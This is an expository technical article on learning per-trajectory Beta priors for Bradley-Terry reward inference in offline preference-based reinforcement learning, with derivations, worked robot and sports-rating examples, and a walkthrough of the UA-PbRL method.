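# Learning informative priors for reward inference from preferences in offline reinforcement learning

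## How are rewards inferred from preferences, and where does a prior come in?

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, using a fixed log of past behaviour and people's judgements about which parts of that behaviour were better. A program first uses the judgements to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. It then trains the policy to maximise this reward. The method is used mainly in robotics and control, though fitting a reward function to people's judgements is also standard in training language models.

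The preference judgements are usually few and noisy, and many reward functions fit them about equally well. A prior is a probability distribution over possible reward functions before taking any judgements into account. Most methods use a flat prior, often implicitly. An informative prior, which can be based on existing knowledge or learned from data, favours some reward functions over others.

### Learning from a fixed log

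For example, a wheeled robot might have to drive from a loading bay to its charging dock. A log holds 400 runs from several control programs. About half follow a long, dry corridor and look almost identical. The rest cut across a wet floor, where the wheels slip, and no two are alike. The log contains positions, speeds and steering commands, but no rewards.

An ordinary reinforcement learning program would learn the task by trial and error, steering, observing the result and the reward, and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines it, the agent (the program that acts) learns only from a fixed dataset of earlier interactions and never queries the environment. This suits tasks in which a bad trial breaks something. However, the new policy may reach states or try actions that the dataset hardly covers, a problem called distribution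 shift. Value estimates are unreliable there, and the agent cannot correct them through further interaction. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field's dominant design principle has therefore been conservatism, which means treating actions outside the data pessimistically.

Writing the missing reward by hand is difficult because a single number must encode competing objectives. The robot should arrive soon, leave the shelves unscratched and save its battery, so the designer must decide, for example, how many seconds a scratch is worth. *RDA* (2026) puts this difficulty at the root of reward design. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well practitioners make such trade-offs. They asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune eight reward weights for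 Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, so that the reward matched an expert's preferences. Five participants worked without an alignment score. They changed the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 20 per cent of test landings. The standard error was also 20 points, which fits one participant succeeding almost completely and the other four failing almost completely. The other six participants saw, after each change, how well their reward agreed with the expert's choices. Their agents reached 63 per cent, after an average of 44 changes. The groups are tiny, but tuning the weights was clearly laborious in both.

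Comparing two recorded clips is easier than demonstrating a task, because it needs only a relative judgement, while a demonstration needs precise guidance about every action (*PrefO2O*, 2026). Annotators usually watch pairs of clips, each taken from a recorded run, and mark the better one. A program then fits a reward model, normally a neural network, to these choices. In the standard setting described in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), the reward model labels every step in the log with a reward, and an off-the-shelf offline algorithm trains the policy on the relabelled log.

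*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) showed that offline training on a reward learned from preferences can produce behaviour that is not in the log. The log contained runs of a simulated robot driving between random points in a 5-by-3 grid maze. A person preferred segments that went counter-clockwise, and the trained policy circled the maze indefinitely, although no logged segment contained a complete lap. The paper also found that, on many standard offline benchmarks, policies trained with every reward replaced by zero or another constant performed about as well as policies trained on the true rewards, or better. Success on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a reward model, because performance depends mostly on the quality of the logged behaviour.

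Settings differ in what stays fixed. In Shin and colleagues' setting, the program records no new runs, but it can choose pairs from the log and ask a person to compare them. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fixes the comparisons as well. Its method, UA-PbRL (uncertainty-aware preference-based reinforcement learning), learns a prior for each run from those same comparisons.

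### The Bradley-Terry model

Write τ for a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, or for a segment of it. The reward model gives each step a reward, and the score r(τ) is the sum of these rewards, often with a discount that makes later steps count for less. Going from scores to choices takes a model of the annotator. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces to Zermelo's work of 1929 on the strengths of players. It treats a comparison as a game that the preferred trajectory wins:

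P(τ₁ beats τ₂) = exp r(τ₁) / (exp r(τ₁) + exp r(τ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)]))

Equal scores give each side a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. If w(τ, τ′) is the number of times annotators preferred τ to τ′, the log-likelihood of all the comparisons D is

log p(D | r) = Σ w(τ, τ′) · [r(τ) − log(exp r(τ) + exp r(τ′))]

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Training a reward model by the usual cross-entropy loss means minimising the negative of this quantity.

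The model assumes that people judge a segment only by its summed reward. *SP3O* (2026) objects that a person could prefer one of two segments with the same sum because of the value of its last state and action. For example, a clip that ends with the robot facing its dock looks better than one that ends in a dead end, even if both earned the same reward on the way. Other models replace summed reward with regret, which is roughly how far each action fell short of the best available one.

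A judgement on a whole trajectory also gives little information about any single step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the related case in which each trajectory has one numerical label. In their analysis, the number of trajectories needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows with the fourth power of the episode's length, one power more than in the known lower bound for data with a reward at every step. Their guarantee for pairwise preferences has the same leading dependence on length.

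### Choosing a zero point

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies each exponential by exp c, which cancels between numerator and denominator. The likelihood is unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of the scores. Ren and Xie note that a uniform shift of all returns is harmless to policy optimisation because it preserves the ranking of policies. Their episodes all have the same length. Where episodes can end early, adding a constant to the reward of every step can change that ranking, even though segments of equal length still compare as before. For example, a robot that earns a bonus for each second on the road gains by taking longer.

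Newman removes the freedom by a convention that Xu and colleagues adopt: the scores of all trajectories sum to zero. A trajectory of average score then has r = 0 and exp r = 1. Let φ(τ) be the win probability of τ, meaning the probability that an annotator prefers it to this average trajectory. The Bradley-Terry formula gives

φ(τ) = exp r(τ) / (exp r(τ) + 1)

Hence 1 − φ(τ) = 1 / (exp r(τ) + 1). Dividing one by the other leaves exp r(τ), and taking logarithms gives

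r(τ) = log[φ(τ) / (1 − φ(τ))]

A trajectory's score is the log odds that it is preferred to the average trajectory, and φ is the probability that it is. A corridor run with φ = 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 and a score of 1.39. A wet-floor run with φ = 0.4 has odds of 2 to 3 and a score of −0.41. The odds that the corridor run is preferred to the wet-floor run are then 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. The average trajectory need not exist in the log. A run's φ can differ from the share of comparisons it won, because a win over a strong trajectory counts for more than a win over a weak one.

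### Prior, posterior and the Beta distribution

Bayes' rule combines the comparisons with a prior p₀(r):

p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) · p₀(r)

The left side is the posterior, the distribution over scores given the comparisons. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with a factor that does not depend on r left out. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) maximises p(D | r) alone. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate maximises the whole right-hand side, or equivalently the log-likelihood plus log p₀(r). The two estimates coincide when p₀ is constant, so Newman observes that maximum likelihood is in this sense equivalent to assuming a uniform prior over scores. That prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is not 1, because it spreads evenly over an infinite line. Under it, the estimated scores can diverge to infinity when there are few comparisons.

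People find it easier to hold beliefs about a win probability than about a log odds, and the Beta distribution is the standard way to express them. Beta(α, β), with α and β positive, has a density over φ proportional to

φ^(α−1) · (1 − φ)^(β−1)

The mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β). Each win against the average trajectory adds one to α, and each loss adds one to β. Xu and colleagues interpret α and β as counts of positive and negative votes.

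To use this distribution as a prior on scores, one has to change variables. The density over r equals the density over φ times dφ/dr, and differentiating the formula for φ gives dφ/dr = φ(1 − φ). The product is proportional to

φ^α · (1 − φ)^β

Over scores, a Beta(α, β) prior has the same form as the Bradley-Terry likelihood of α wins and β losses against the average trajectory, so it has the same effect as adding those fictitious games to the data. Newman credits Whelan with observing that Beta(1, 1) amounts to one win and one loss. This prior is uniform over win probability, but over scores it is the logistic distribution, which peaks at zero. A uniform prior over scores corresponds to α = β = 0, which adds no fictitious games.

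Suppose a wet-floor run has met the average trajectory four times and won three. The MLE is φ = 3/4, a score of 1.10. Under a Beta(2, 2) prior the totals become five wins and three losses, and the MAP estimate falls to φ = 5/8, a score of 0.51. With 30 wins in 40 games the same prior hardly matters: 32 wins and 12 losses give a score of 0.98. (The estimate here maximises the density over r. Maximising over φ instead would give 2/3 in the first case, because the peak of a density moves when the variable changes.)

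The prior also sets the zero point of the scores. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) uses the prior's mean to fix the location of the scores, which does not affect any probability of winning. Newman notes that the scores no longer need normalising under his prior. Zero is then the strength of the imagined opponent, and the fitted scores average only roughly to zero. With Beta(1, 1) on every trajectory and a free score for each, the probabilities of beating that opponent average exactly one half at the MAP estimate, but the scores need not sum to zero.

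### Kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Knowing more about a fair coin doesn't help anyone predict how it will land. Someone who wonders whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but can look it up. The two kinds of uncertainty can occur together. A weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or may estimate it at 20 per cent from hardly any data.

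Annotators are one source of chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model a person who sees the same two clips twice may choose differently, and a run with φ = 0.8 loses a fifth of its games against the average trajectory however many it plays. *RewardUQ* (2026) draws the consequence that all of this noise sits in the preference label. The reward function behind it is fixed but unknown, so uncertainty about the reward is purely epistemic. (Some models add random noise to the reward itself, and there the conclusion fails.)

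The environment is another source of randomness. On the wet floor, the same steering command sends the robot to different places. Xu and colleagues built a grid world with a region where a random action replaces the agent's chosen action with probability 0.1. Collecting more comparisons would not reduce the randomness in that region.

Epistemic uncertainty about a score depends on how much evidence there is about it. The corridor runs are nearly identical, so a comparison involving one is informative about all of them. Each wet-floor run has only its own one or two comparisons and whatever the reward model generalizes from similar runs. Suppose the evidence gives Beta(40, 10) for a corridor run and Beta(4, 1) for a wet-floor run. Both have a mean of 0.8, so a reward model that outputs a single number gives both the same score, even though the standard deviation is 0.06 for the corridor run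 and 0.16 for the wet-floor run.

Xu and colleagues designed their experiments so that comparisons are scarce where the environment is random. Noisy regions produce more varied trajectories, so each trajectory appears in fewer comparisons. In these experiments, a policy that avoids poorly known rewards therefore also avoids slippery ground. This does not hold in general, because a wet-floor route that annotators had compared a thousand times would have a well-known score but still be slippery.

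An engineer with access to the robot and the annotators can reduce epistemic uncertainty by sending the robot across the wet floor again, collecting more comparisons and correcting the score. This isn't possible with a fixed log, and policy training makes the problem worse, because a search for high reward finds scores that are too high by luck as readily as scores that are truly high. Annotator noise averages out where comparisons are plentiful, and a policy can plan around slippery ground if the log shows how the wheels behave there. But if a rarely compared run has an inflated score, the log has too few comparisons to correct it, and the robot acts on the error.

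Whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, although textbooks often define this uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In Young's example, all training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while every label in a second region equals the same hidden bit. A single observation from the second region would reveal the bit, but no amount of data from the first carries any information about it. Similarly, a thousand more comparisons among the robot's logged runs would sharpen the scores of the wet-floor runs. But unless the reward model ties the loading ramp, which no run used, to places the log does cover, those comparisons would add no information about the ramp, and the posterior over its reward would be the same as the prior.

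## What goes wrong with a uniform prior?

A "uniform prior" can be flat over scores or over win probabilities, and the two priors have very different effects. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, calls the flat prior over scores the Haldane prior and the one over win probabilities the Bayes-Laplace prior. Offline work usually uses maximum likelihood, which implies the Haldane prior. The algorithm in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, fits its reward function this way.

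### Flat over scores

Suppose a flat prior on the score runs from −100 to 100. A win probability between 1 and 99 per cent requires a score between −4.6 and 4.6, which holds less than 5 per cent of the prior. Over the rest, the trajectory beats the average trajectory nearly always or nearly never. With bounds of −1,000 and 1,000, the middle range holds less than half a per cent, and its share goes to zero as the bounds go to infinity. Over φ, the unbounded flat prior has a density proportional to 1/[φ(1 − φ)], which rises without limit as φ approaches 0 or 1.

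Whelan compares priors by the results they make likely before any data arrive. Suppose two annotators each compare a trajectory with the average trajectory. The chance of one win and one loss is a third under the Bayes-Laplace prior, Beta(1, 1), and a quarter under Beta(½, ½). It approaches zero as both parameters shrink towards zero, which gives the Haldane prior. That prior is flat over scores, so a flat prior over scores implies near certainty that two annotators will agree, which is a strange assumption for noisy judgements.

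A uniform prior does no harm when every trajectory has plenty of wins and losses, because the likelihood then has a clear peak, which the prior does not move.

### When there is no finite estimate

Zermelo and later Ford showed that the likelihood has a finite maximum exactly when the graph of preferences is strongly connected. In this graph, each trajectory is a point and each preference is an arrow from the winner to the loser. It is strongly connected if one can get from any trajectory to any other by following the arrows. When a finite maximum exists, it is unique apart from the choice of zero point.

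Hunter (2004) explains why in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. If the trajectories can be split into two groups, A and B, that annotators never compared with each other, the data contain no information about how the scores in A compare with those in B. If annotators did compare the groups and the trajectory from A won every time, adding a constant to all the scores in A makes each of those wins more probable and doesn't affect comparisons within either group, so the likelihood keeps rising however large the constant becomes.

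One undefeated or winless item is enough to break the condition. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the 2008 American football season as a real example. The Detroit Lions won no games, so the model has no maximum likelihood estimate for that season. Analysts often delete such items. Newman dropped three of 66 vervet monkeys from a dominance dataset for this reason. Hunter dropped four racing drivers who had come last in every race they entered, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010).

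Most preference datasets are much sparser than a football season, so deletion is not an option. If annotators label 500 pairs of segments cut at random from a long log, they will rarely see the same segment twice, and nearly every segment will have only one win or one loss. If each segment had its own free score, maximum likelihood would push the two scores in every pair infinitely far apart.

A reward model avoids part of this problem because it computes all the scores with one function. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that disconnected comparisons are not a problem when the items share a scoring function. But the rewards can still diverge if the network ranks every labelled pair as the annotators did, which a large network can usually do with a few hundred labels. Doubling all its rewards then doubles every lead. For a pair with a lead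 of 1, the predicted probability of the annotators' choice rises from 73 to 88 per cent, and a second doubling raises it to 98 per cent. Each doubling raises the likelihood, so no finite rewards maximise it. The likelihood stops rising only if the network cannot fit all the labels, for instance because two annotators disagreed about the same pair.

Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, but it affects an offline algorithm that weighs reward against a penalty for leaving the data, because the same penalty counts for less when rewards are larger.

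### One fictitious win and one fictitious loss

Newman replaces the flat prior over scores with Beta(1, 1), which acts like adding one win and one loss for each trajectory against an imagined average trajectory. Expressed over scores, this prior is the logistic distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.81 and 95 per cent of its probability between −3.66 and 3.66. The added games link every trajectory to the average one in both directions, so the graph is strongly connected whatever the annotators did, and a finite maximum always exists.

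Newman finds that maximum by iteration. Write λ(τ) = exp r(τ) for the strength of a trajectory. Starting from any positive values, a program replaces each strength in turn by

λ(τ) ← [1/(λ(τ) + 1) + Σ w(τ, τ′) · λ(τ′)/(λ(τ) + λ(τ′))] / [1/(λ(τ) + 1) + Σ w(τ′, τ)/(λ(τ) + λ(τ′))]

where both sums run over the other trajectories τ′. Each win adds to the numerator the current probability that τ would have lost that game, so an upset counts for more than an expected win. Each loss adds to the denominator the probability that τ would have won it, divided by λ(τ). The values stop changing when the improbability of the wins balances that of the losses. The two terms 1/(λ(τ) + 1) are the fictitious games, and without them the formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate.

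The program should update the strengths one at a time, because Fang and colleagues report that the version without a prior can diverge if it updates them all at once and most comparisons are between two sets of items. The prior slows convergence. On 1,000 simulated players with 50,000 games, Newman's method needed 12 rounds on average without the prior and 185 with it, though Zermelo's older method needed more than 1,200 in both cases. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi, 2025) extends the iteration and its logistic prior to rankings of three or more items, which would suit annotators who put several clips in order.

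For a trajectory whose opponents all have a fixed score of 0, the iteration finishes in one step and gives a strength of (1 + wins)/(1 + losses). A trajectory with n wins and no losses therefore gets a score of log(n + 1). Under a normal prior with standard deviation 1, its estimated score r solves r(1 + exp r) = n. The table also includes a wider normal prior with the same standard deviation as the logistic prior.

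| Wins, with no losses | No prior (MLE) | Logistic prior | Normal prior, s.d. 1 | Normal prior, s.d. 1.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 10 | infinite | 2.40 | 1.63 | 2.50 |
| 100 | infinite | 4.62 | 3.36 | 4.32 |

Maximum likelihood gives the same infinite score after one win as after a hundred. Both the logistic and the standard normal prior give finite scores that grow with the evidence, but the standard normal shrinks them much more towards zero, mostly because it is narrower. Scores under the wider normal prior stay within 0.3 of those under the logistic throughout. They are higher after a few wins but lower after many, because a normal density falls faster far from zero.

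### Choosing among the classical priors

Statisticians have proposed many priors for paired comparisons, mostly with sports or taste tests in mind. Whelan judged them by four criteria:

- Swapping two teams should leave the prior unchanged.
- So should swapping the meaning of winning and losing.
- The prior should be proper, with a total probability of 1.
- Adding a team that plays no games should not change the predictions about the other teams.

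The last three also apply directly to trajectories. An annotator who marks the worse clip of each pair gives the same information as one who marks the better clip, so the scores should be the same. A log may also contain thousands of segments that nobody compared, and these should not affect the scores of the compared segments.

The Haldane prior fails only the third criterion. The family of priors that Davidson and Solomon proposed in 1973 is proper, and in effect adds fictitious games between the real competitors. In the version that meets the first two criteria, every pair plays the same number of fictitious games. Each new competitor therefore adds fictitious games for all the others, so this version fails the fourth criterion. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for a prior meant to add little information, also fails the fourth. Whelan calculates that under the Jeffreys prior, two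 teams that meet twice have a 25 per cent chance of winning one game each. Adding a third team that never plays lowers the chance to about 22 per cent.

In 1984, Chen and Smith used a Dirichlet prior, which treats the strengths as shares of a fixed total. This prior fails the second criterion because reversing every result turns each strength into its reciprocal, and the reciprocals of Dirichlet shares have a different distribution. Caron and Doucet put an independent gamma distribution on each strength. They show that the shares of the total then follow a Dirichlet distribution, so the same objection applies to their prior.

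Two of the families Whelan examined pass all four tests. One is an independent normal distribution on each score, with mean zero and a common variance. The other is Beta(η, η) on each win probability, which adds η fictitious wins and η fictitious losses for every trajectory. Newman's prior has η = 1, and an earlier rating system for American college hockey used η = ½.

Even a prior that fails one of the criteria can be much better than no prior. Caron and Doucet applied their prior to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in which 87 drivers took part in 36 races. One driver, P. Jones, entered a single race and finished fourth. Maximum likelihood gave him a score of 2.74, compared with 0.67 for M. Martin, who drove in all 36 races and finished twelfth on average. A policy trained on these scores would imitate Jones. With the prior, the posterior mean was 0.11 for Jones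 (standard deviation 0.48) and 0.79 for Martin (standard deviation 0.17).

Whelan's criteria don't specify the strength of the prior, which can change the ranking. With η = 0.1, a trajectory that has won its only game scores 2.40, and one that has won nine out of ten scores 2.11, if all their opponents have score 0. With η = 1, they score 0.69 and 1.61, so the order reverses. Yan found a similar reversal in an earlier method, which adds a small number ε of wins in each direction between every pair of competitors. In an example with four competitors, the second ranked above the fourth at ε = 0.1 and below it at ε = 0.5. Yan instead adds the fictitious wins only between competitors that have met, which keeps the ranking in the example the same for every ε from 0.001 to 2. This works only if the comparisons link all the competitors, which random pairs of segments rarely do.

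The alternative is to estimate the prior's strength from the data. For the NASCAR ratings, Caron and Doucet inferred the shape parameter of their gamma prior along with the drivers' scores. In a separate test, they fitted scores to 95 months of chess results among 8,631 players and predicted the results of the next five months. Penalising extreme scores improved the predictions, and averaging over the whole posterior improved them further.

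### Priors hidden in a neural network

Engineers who train a reward network by maximum likelihood rarely write down a prior, but their training settings act as one. The network's structure rules out most combinations of scores because it gives similar segments similar rewards. Weight decay, bounded outputs and early stopping restrict the scores further.

Weight decay adds a penalty (c/2)·‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is the list of the network's weights. Apart from a constant, the penalty is minus the logarithm of a normal density with mean zero and variance 1/c. Minimising the summed loss plus the penalty therefore gives a MAP estimate of the weights. (This holds for an explicit penalty. Some optimisers shrink the weights in a separate step, and the match is then only approximate.)

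In a linear reward model, r(τ) = θ · f(τ), where f(τ) is a list of features summed over the steps, the prior over θ gives each score a normal prior with variance ‖f(τ)‖²/c. The difference between two scores has variance ‖f(τ) − f(τ′)‖²/c, so two nearly identical corridor runs must have nearly the same score, and a win for one raises both. There is no such simple formula for a deep network. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses a reward network that keeps an explicit normal distribution over its weights and biases instead of single values.

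Most programs average the loss over the comparisons. If they also keep c fixed, weight decay differs from a true prior. Multiplying the objective by the number of comparisons n turns the average back into a sum, but the penalty becomes (nc/2)·‖θ‖². The implied prior therefore narrows as data accumulate, and its influence doesn't fade as a true prior's would. In the example with opponents at score 0, a penalty of r²/2 on the average loss gives a score of 0.40 after either one win or ten.

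Bounding the outputs is a cruder restriction. A common design passes each step's reward through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1. A segment of 50 steps can then score anything from −50 to 50, and a lead of 5 over another segment gives it a win probability above 99 per cent. The bound therefore still permits extreme confidence, and if the network can rank every labelled pair correctly, training pushes its outputs towards the limits.

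Early stopping limits how far the scores can move from their starting point. For example, if a free score r starts at 0 and follows gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of a single win against an opponent at 0, then with very small steps it satisfies r + exp r = t + 1, where t is the step size times the number of steps. The score is 0.44 at t = 1, 2.18 at t = 10 and 4.57 at t = 100, and it keeps growing. Stopping at t = 1.69 gives log 2, as Newman's prior does. But after ten wins with the summed loss, the same stopping time gives 2.72 and Newman's prior gives 2.40, so early stopping only roughly imitates that prior. Engineers usually choose the stopping time by checking predictions on held-out comparisons, which is a crude way of setting the strength of a prior from data.

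### One prior for every trajectory

Whelan's first criterion excludes prior knowledge that distinguishes between teams, on the grounds that using it to rate them would be unfair. This is sensible for a league table, since no team should start the season with a bonus for its reputation. But fairness is not a concern for recorded runs, and an engineer who ignores what they know about a particular run loses information.

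Suppose a corridor run and a wet-floor run have each won one game against an opponent at score 0. Under Newman's prior, both score 0.69. But suppose the corridor run is almost a copy of many others, and annotators' choices about those justify a Beta(8, 2) prior for it. That prior counts as eight wins and two losses, so adding the run's one win gives nine wins and two losses, for a score of 1.50. No comparable evidence exists for the wet-floor run, so it should stay at 0.69. A shared prior cannot produce both scores, because the two runs have the same record and making the prior stronger or weaker changes their scores equally. Giving Beta(8, 2) to every trajectory would not help either, because it mostly raises all the scores together, and comparisons depend only on the differences between scores.

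A network's hidden priors are more flexible because they link the scores of similar runs, but weight decay cannot favour a particular run in advance. If the last layer is a weighted sum, reversing the signs of its weights reverses the sign of every score and leaves the penalty unchanged. Before any comparisons, a run that follows the dry corridor and one that skids into a shelf are therefore each as likely to score above zero as below it. To favour one over the other, the prior needs a separate α and β for each run, which UA-PbRL is designed to learn.

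## How is a prior learned from the comparisons themselves?

UA-PbRL learns a separate Beta prior for each trajectory from the annotators' comparisons alone. This is a form of empirical Bayes, which estimates a prior's parameters from data instead of fixing them beforehand. The method first finds the parameters α and β for each trajectory, then combines the resulting prior with the comparisons to compute a score. Because it uses the comparisons in both steps, it risks counting the same evidence twice.

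### Counting votes

In a discrete environment with few states and actions, the same segments recur, so a program can find α and β by counting. For each comparison, it adds one to the α of the preferred segment and one to the β of the other. If both parameters start at 1, a segment with five wins and two losses has a Beta(6, 3) prior. The ratio of α to β reflects how often annotators preferred the segment, and α + β reflects how many comparisons included it.

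The method's developers have cited disagreement between annotators and a shortage of comparisons as separate reasons to distrust a score. A workshop version of the work, *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024), attributes the uncertainty to annotators' diverse backgrounds. The full paper attributes it to a shortage of comparisons, which α + β measures. *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a Beta prior to tune robot policies without a reward model, returns to differences between groups of people.

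Some segments can appear in far more comparisons than others. In the first of three grid worlds, Xu and colleagues recorded 500 trajectories from each of two policies and compared eight-step segments. A tenth of the segments appeared in at most three comparisons and nine tenths in at most 11, but one appeared in 1,277. If α and β both started at 1, they would add up to 1,279 for that segment and 3 for a segment that appeared once.

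This way of counting ignores the strength of the opponent. A win adds one to α whether the opponent is the best segment in the data or the worst, although φ is the probability of beating an average trajectory. For example, suppose a trajectory has a true score of 1, and its opponents are evenly split between scores of 2 and −2. It would beat an average trajectory 73 per cent of the time, but it wins only 61 per cent of its comparisons, so its counts imply a score of 0.45. The second step of the method takes the opponents' scores into account, but the prior still pulls the estimate towards 0.45.

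### A network in place of counts

Counting fails when states and actions are continuous. In the mazes that Xu and colleagues used, a segment is 100 steps of real-valued positions and actions, and two runs never produce exactly the same segment. Counting would therefore give nearly every segment a prior of Beta(2, 1) or Beta(1, 2). Two almost identical corridor runs would get opposite priors if one won its only comparison and the other lost its only comparison.

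UA-PbRL therefore uses a prior model, a neural network that takes a trajectory as input and outputs its α and β. The network is a small transformer, an architecture designed for sequences, with one layer and four attention heads. Because similar inputs usually produce similar outputs, a comparison involving one corridor run also changes α and β for the others. The network can also produce a prior for a run that nobody compared, whereas counting would leave that run at Beta(1, 1).

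Xu and colleagues argue that networks can detect when annotators have often compared similar trajectories. In their mazes, α + β should therefore be larger for the safe runs, which resemble each other more than the risky ones do. Whether α + β grows with the number of similar comparisons depends on how the training objective weights them.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar network for language models. The network outputs a utility score and a confidence score for each response, then uses these to compute the mean of a Beta distribution and the sum of its two parameters, which keeps the direction of a preference separate from the amount of evidence. This Beta distribution describes the probability that one particular response beats another, whereas the one in UA-PbRL describes the probability that a single trajectory beats an average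 opponent and can therefore serve as a prior on that trajectory's score.

### The training objective

Nobody can tell the prior model the correct α and β for a trajectory, so the training objective has to define what makes a good pair. Xu and colleagues use variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the closest member of a simple family of distributions. Here the family is the Beta distributions. Let p(φ) be the initial belief, Beta(1, 1), and q(φ) the network's output, Beta(α, β). The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Bayes' rule gives

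log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | φ)] − KL(q ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ p(φ | D))

where E_q is the average over q. The left side, called the log evidence, does not depend on q. A change in q that raises the first two terms on the right must therefore lower the last one by the same amount, bringing q closer to the posterior. The first two terms together are the evidence lower bound, because they can never exceed log p(D). A program can compute them without knowing the posterior.

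The first term is high when q favours values of φ that make the observed results likely. Each win should contribute the average of log φ, and each loss the average of log(1 − φ). *On a divergence-based prior analysis of stick-breaking processes*, a 2023 paper on a different statistical problem, lists the formulas:

E_q[log φ] = ψ(α) − ψ(α + β)

E_q[log(1 − φ)] = ψ(β) − ψ(α + β)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function Γ. For large x, ψ(x) is close to log x.

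The second term is a penalty for moving away from the initial belief. When that belief is Beta(1, 1), the penalty is

KL(q ‖ p) = log[Γ(α + β) / (Γ(α)·Γ(β))] + (α − 1)·[ψ(α) − ψ(α + β)] + (β − 1)·[ψ(β) − ψ(α + β)]

Without it, a single lost comparison would push the network towards predicting with certainty that the trajectory always loses. The table shows the bound for a trajectory with one loss and no wins.

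| Network's output | Average log-likelihood | KL penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Beta(1, 2) | −0.50 | 0.19 | −0.69 |
| Beta(1, 10) | −0.10 | 1.40 | −1.50 |

Beta(1, 10) fits the loss best but has a large penalty. The bound is highest at Beta(1, 2), which counting also gives. There, q is the exact posterior, so the bound equals the log evidence for one loss under Beta(1, 1), which is log ½. More generally, if a trajectory has its own free α and β, the bound is highest when each parameter is one plus the corresponding count.

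For a loss, the objective printed in the paper subtracts the average of log φ, whereas this bound adds the average of log(1 − φ). Both terms increase as φ falls, but the printed objective has no maximum in this example. With β = 1, it equals 1 − log α, which rises without limit as α approaches zero. Using log(1 − φ), the log probability of the loss, restores the bound.

Xu and colleagues also multiply the KL penalty by 0.1 in their maze and robot experiments, which gives the comparisons more influence relative to the initial belief. They train the prior model with this objective until it converges before training the reward model.

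### From the prior to a score

Over scores, the Beta prior is proportional to φ^α · (1 − φ)^β. *Logistic regression models* (2025) writes out the full density:

p₀(r) = exp(αr) / [B(α, β) · (1 + exp r)^(α+β)]

The beta function B(α, β) makes the total probability 1. Whelan identifies this as a generalised logistic distribution of Type IV.

The density peaks at r = log(α/β), which is 1.39 for Beta(8, 2). Far above the peak it falls like exp(−βr), and far below it like exp(αr). The two fictitious losses in Beta(8, 2) therefore limit high scores much less than the eight fictitious wins limit low ones. A score 2 above the peak has about eight times the density of a score 2 below it.

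Adding the logarithm of the prior to the log-likelihood gives the MAP objective. Apart from a constant, it is

log p(D | r) + Σ [α(τ) · r(τ) − (α(τ) + β(τ)) · log(exp r(τ) + 1)]

The sum runs over all trajectories, and each term is the log-likelihood of α fictitious wins and β fictitious losses against an opponent with a score of 0. The counts α and β need not be whole numbers, so the network may output 7.3 wins.

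At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. With λ(τ) = exp r(τ), this condition reads

α/(λ(τ) + 1) + Σ w(τ, τ′) · λ(τ′)/(λ(τ) + λ(τ′)) = λ(τ) · [β/(λ(τ) + 1) + Σ w(τ′, τ)/(λ(τ) + λ(τ′))]

where α and β belong to τ. Dividing by the square bracket leaves λ(τ) alone on the right. UA-PbRL turns this equation into an update rule by computing the left side from the current strengths:

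λ(τ) ← [α/(λ(τ) + 1) + Σ w(τ, τ′) · λ(τ′)/(λ(τ) + λ(τ′))] / [β/(λ(τ) + 1) + Σ w(τ′, τ)/(λ(τ) + λ(τ′))]

The new score is the logarithm of the new strength. With α = β = 1, this is Newman's rule.

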